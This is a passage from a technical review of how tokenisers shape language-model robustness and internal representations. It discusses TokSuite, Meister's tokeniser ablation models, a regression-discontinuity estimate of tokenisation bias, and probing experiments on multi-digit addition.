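They conclude that the tokeniser, not the amount of text, determines robustness. The check suggests that the amount of text matters little, since no score moved by more than 0.04 and most moved by 0.01 to 0.03, about as much as scores vary between runs with different starting weights. But it doesn't show a stable effect of the tokeniser, because Comma had a clear lead with the same number of tokens and lost it with the same amount of text.

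The check didn't include GPT-2's tokeniser, one of the tokenisers most affected by the choice. Comma is a reasonable stand-in, because its model was trained on only 6% more text than GPT-2's in the main experiment. However, the check covers only answers to questions. Activations may be more sensitive to the amount of text, so anyone who finds an internal difference between the GPT-2 and Gemma versions should repeat the measurement on models trained on equal amounts of text. The training code for both versions is public.

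### Meister's 220 models

*Tokenizer ablations* (Meister, 2026) releases 220 models with 94 tokenisers. The models range from 0.22 to 1.27 billion parameters and fall into five groups by size and training data. Within a group, every model was trained on the same documents in the same order with the same optimiser settings.

Even when only the tokeniser changes, the same documents produce different numbers of tokens, training sequences begin and end at different places, and a context window of fixed length holds different amounts of text. The release calls this "the effect under study, not a confound to remove". That is reasonable for studying what happens when a developer changes the tokeniser, but less helpful for finding out why. If one model represents distant context poorly, the cause could be its small tokens themselves, or that less text fitted into its window during training.

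The two collections suit different questions. TokSuite has the four families' actual tokenisers, but these differ in many ways at once. Meister built most of the tokenisers in the newer release for that release, and many differ in only one choice, such as the algorithm (BPE or Unigram), the pre-tokenisation rules, or the text used to build the vocabulary. The release includes models with Llama 3's tokeniser but none with those of GPT-2, Qwen or Gemma. The tokeniser with "gpt2" in its name takes only its pre-tokenisation rules from GPT-2.

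Changing only the tokeniser still doesn't show which of its properties caused a result. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) compared properties of tokenisers with the performance of their models. Models whose tokenisers split numbers at the thousands, as a comma would, tended to score lower on an English grammar test (rank correlation −0.51). But the five Unigram tokenisers all split numbers into single digits, and their models had some of the highest grammar scores, so the correlation largely reflected the difference between Unigram and BPE. Similarly, the share of names in program code that a tokeniser split correlated with the loss on ordinary text in 31 languages (0.57), but the correlation was only 0.17 among tokenisers that used plain BPE.

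The architecture also limits what the release can show about split words. It has a component that mixes each token with the one before it, which might let the model combine fragments sooner than GPT-2 or Llama does. It also feeds vectors for the current token directly into attention layers, so the token's identity may be easier to read with a probe in late layers. TokSuite's standard Llama design is closer to most released models. Anyone who uses Meister's models has to add the start token by hand, because training used one and the tokeniser files don't insert it.

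Lopardo and colleagues used two further collections of models that could serve the same purpose. One has 54 English models of 350 million parameters, which vary in how the vocabulary was built and how the tokeniser applies it. The other, VISTA, has separate models for English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic and Vietnamese, with BPE and Unigram tokenisers in up to eight vocabulary sizes.

### Strings just inside and just outside the vocabulary

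Researchers can also estimate the effect of a vocabulary entry without training a second model. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that the developer chooses in advance where BPE stops adding tokens. With a limit of 32,000, the string ranked 31,990th becomes a token and the string ranked 32,010th doesn't, although they were almost equally worth adding by BPE's criterion. The model therefore receives the first string whole and the second in pieces, usually two.

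Comparing all strings inside the vocabulary with all those outside it would be misleading, because the ones inside are much more common. Close to the cutoff, this difference almost disappears. Economists use the same approach, called a regression discontinuity design, to compare people who just passed and just failed an exam. Lesci and colleagues apply it in three steps:

1. Continue running BPE beyond the cutoff to find out which strings would have come next.
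2. For each string near the cutoff, calculate the log probability that the trained model gives to its characters, averaged over the contexts in which it appears.
3. Fit a smooth trend across the ranks, with a jump at the cutoff.

The model for the last step is

$$Y_v=f(r_v)+\psi W_v+\varepsilon_v$$

where $Y_v$ is the average log probability of string $v$, $r_v$ is its rank, and $W_v$ is 1 if the string is in the vocabulary and 0 if it isn't. The function $f$ is the trend, here a straight line, $\varepsilon_v$ is the remaining variation, and $\psi$ is the jump, which estimates the effect of making the string a single token.

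In a model with 57 million parameters outside its embedding tables, the average log probability at the cutoff was −7.72 for strings in the vocabulary and −10.60 for those outside it. This jump of 2.88 nats means that being a single token made a string more than 17 times ($e^{2.88}$) as probable. In models with 340 and 850 million parameters, the jump was only about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

A perfect model would have no jump, because it would give the string its true probability however the tokeniser split it. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 32,000 would have a loss of about 10.4 nats on every token, so splitting a string into two tokens instead of one would give a jump of that size. During training, the jump fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps and then slowly grew again, so more training doesn't necessarily remove it.

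The estimate was stable with at least 1,000 strings on each side of the cutoff and unstable with fewer than 500. But it applies only to strings near the cutoff, which are rarer than most tokens. The jump was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000, where the strings at the cutoff are more common. The experiments also used only English. So neither 17 nor 2.7 is a reliable correction factor for a word that Gemma keeps whole and GPT-2 splits. The result does show that such a word can get different probabilities in two models because of the tokenisers alone.

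The same design could work for activations. The researcher would replace the log probability with a measure such as a probe's accuracy at the last token of each string, and look for a jump at the cutoff. The jump would combine the training effect with the measurement effect, because a string outside the vocabulary is split in both training and testing. The design would also require a tokeniser whose next merges are known. Lesci and colleagues trained their own tokenisers and models because developers rarely publish enough detail to reproduce a tokeniser.

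### Three-digit addition with separate input and output tokens

A language model normally uses the same tokeniser for the text it reads and the text it predicts. Suites such as TokSuite can't show whether the tokenisation of the input or of the output matters more. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) separated the two in small models that learned to add three-digit numbers.

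Each model had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. The vocabulary contained every whole number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could present 347 in the input as one token or as three digits, and could do the same with the answer, which gave four combinations. Only the answer counted towards the training loss.

The output format changes what the model has to do at the equals sign. For 347 + 231 = 578, a model that outputs digits needs only the first digit at this point and can work out the others later. A model that outputs whole numbers has to choose 578 from 1,000 options in one step, and the loss treats 579 like any other wrong answer.

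In the main experiment, Baeumel and colleagues wrote every number backwards, turning 578 into 875. This puts the units first, so the model never needs a later digit to work out the current one. They trained 720 models with different starting weights and settings, selected the five most accurate for each combination, and averaged their accuracy on 500 new sums.

| Input | Output | Whole answer | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
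|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 0.853 | 0.857 | 0.922 | 0.964 |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output format determines how well the models learn, because models with the same output format had similar training curves. The accuracies of the selected models support this less clearly. With whole-number output, changing the input from whole numbers to digits raised accuracy from 0.853 to 0.989, so the input format mattered too.

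The researchers then trained linear probes to read each digit of the answer from the activation at the equals sign. In models that output one digit at a time, the probes could read the units digit, which the model outputs first, but scored near chance (0.10) on the other two. In models that output whole numbers, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer, although the units digit was harder to read when the input was also in whole numbers. The models therefore seem to compute only what they need for the next token, which Baeumel and colleagues call the minimal computation hypothesis.

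They repeated the experiment with numbers in the normal order, where the first digit can depend on the later ones. In 347 + 254, the hundreds digits add up to 5, but a carry makes the answer 601. The next table shows how accurately linear probes read the later digits in the last layer of models that output digits.

| Input | Second digit, reversed order | Second digit, normal order | Third digit, reversed order | Third digit, normal order |
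|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Whole numbers | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The models represent later digits when the current digit depends on them, even though the loss at that position doesn't directly reward this. The table also weakens the claim that a model's internals depend on the output format and hardly on the input. In normal order, the way people usually write numbers, changing the input format raised the score for the second digit from 0.29 to 0.69.

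Probing at the equals sign may therefore give different results for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 because of their tokenisers. Llama 3 can produce a three-digit answer as one token, while Qwen 3 produces one digit at a time. If the last digit is readable at the equals sign only in Llama 3, Qwen may compute it two positions later, so the result doesn't show that Llama is better at arithmetic. The researcher should also probe Qwen just before it outputs the last digit.

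Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 papers on numerical reasoning from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models' tokenisers split numbers. Another 83 compared models that output numbers one digit at a time with models that output several digits at a time, without pointing out the difference. Of the remaining 26 papers, 20 tested only one kind of model and 6 used models whose tokenisers Baeumel and colleagues couldn't classify. As they acknowledge, the survey shows how often papers fail to mention tokenisation but not how often the omission affected their conclusions.

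### Does the addition result apply to language?

Part of the argument applies to any language model, since one that stores " empowers" as a single token has to predict the whole word in one step, while one that splits it has to predict only " em" first. But we can't infer from this how differently two language models will represent the word before producing it.

The clearest result, that later digits are unreadable, probably doesn't carry over to language. It came from reversed addition, where the later digits don't help the model choose the first. The fragments of a word are more closely connected. If a model gives " em" a high probability, that is probably because it expects "empowers" or another word that begins the same way. Language is therefore more like normal-order addition, where the models did represent some of what came next.

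The training also differed from that of a language model. In these experiments every possible answer was about equally common, while BPE makes whole-word tokens out of frequent strings. Language models also learn to predict nearly every token in a text, not only the answers to questions. Baeumel and colleagues consider it an open question whether the findings extend to language, and they describe mixed evidence on whether tokens that follow word structure help models.

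Baeumel and colleagues cite earlier work in which released models with multi-digit tokens had a separate pathway for each of three digit positions, while models with single-digit tokens had only one pathway. These models also differed in other ways, so the tokeniser may not be the cause. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports a more controlled test, in which models learned six-digit addition with one of two tokenisers. Probes could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 when tokens had up to three digits, as in Llama 3, but not when most six-digit numbers were single tokens. This may be because there are 900,000 six-digit numbers, so each token appears only rarely in training.

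Together, these experiments are good evidence that a tokeniser can change what a model represents about numbers. They are only a reason to check whether the same is true of words. A researcher who probes two models for the word each is about to produce should report how many tokens each model uses for that word, and give separate results for words that are one token in both.

### Using a suite as a yardstick

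A researcher can use TokSuite to estimate how much of a difference between released models the tokeniser could produce. For a comparison of GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the procedure would be:

1. Choose the stimuli, layers, reading rule and score, and measure the difference between the released models.
2. Make the same measurement, without changing anything, on the two TokSuite models that have GPT-2's and Gemma 2's tokenisers.
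3. Make it again on models that share a tokeniser but have different starting weights.
4. Compare the sizes and directions of the three differences.

Suppose a probe is 8 points more accurate in Gemma than in GPT-2, and different starting weights change its accuracy by 2 points. If the probe is 6 points more accurate in the TokSuite model with Gemma's tokeniser than in the one with GPT-2's, the tokeniser could explain most of the gap. If it is only 1 point more accurate, the tokeniser is a less likely explanation. If it is 6 points less accurate, the tokeniser may be offsetting an even larger difference between the released models.

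Trying this with robustness requires no new experiments, because Altıntaş and colleagues also gave their altered questions to released models. The numbers are again the average share of accuracy lost.

| Models | Llama 3 tokeniser | Qwen 3 tokeniser | Gemma 2 tokeniser | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokSuite, equal tokens | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| TokSuite, equal text | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
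| Released, 1 to 2 billion parameters | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Released, 8 to 9 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The spread among the smaller released models is 0.04, barely more than the 0.03 that came from different starting weights, so ranking them would be unwise. Among the larger ones the spread is 0.08, and Llama is the least robust, although its tokeniser did slightly better than the other two when the TokSuite models read equal text. Llama's lower robustness therefore probably has another cause, such as its training data. Altıntaş and colleagues write that tokenisers alone produce as much variation as there is among released models, which is true of all fourteen tokenisers together but not of these three.

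The tokeniser's effect depends on the rest of the model, so a researcher can't simply subtract its share of a difference. In the earlier detokenisation example, GPT-2's more frequent splitting accounted for a delay of about 0.8 layers in GPT-2 XL's architecture but only 0.2 in Gemma's. TokSuite's models use rotary position encoding, as Gemma does, so they would probably show a delay close to 0.2 layers, which would understate the tokeniser's effect in GPT-2.

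Another limitation is that the TokSuite models were trained on relatively little text. Altıntaş and colleagues note that Gemma 2 2B trained on 2 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many as a TokSuite model. A tokeniser's effect might shrink or grow over such a long run, and the jump that Lesci and colleagues measured was still growing late in training.

Similarity scores such as CKA need extra care. The TokSuite models began with the same weights, which may make their activations more alike than those of independently initialised models. A low score between two TokSuite models would then be more informative than a high one. Sharing a tokeniser can also raise similarity. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares released models by the words that their layers decode to. At three-quarters of the models' depth, its baseline for similarity unrelated to the prompt was 0.068 for pairs with the same tokeniser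 and 0.012 for other pairs, so each kind of pair needs its own baseline.

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have run a probe, CKA or activation patching across TokSuite and compared the results with a difference between released model families. *Alignment without Transfer* comes close to the first half of this, as it measured how the choice of tokeniser changes the layer at which translations match. Steger and colleagues compared activations in models trained on different random segmentations, which varies how the tokeniser splits text but not its vocabulary. Neither study compared its results with the difference between two released families, such as GPT-2 and Gemma.
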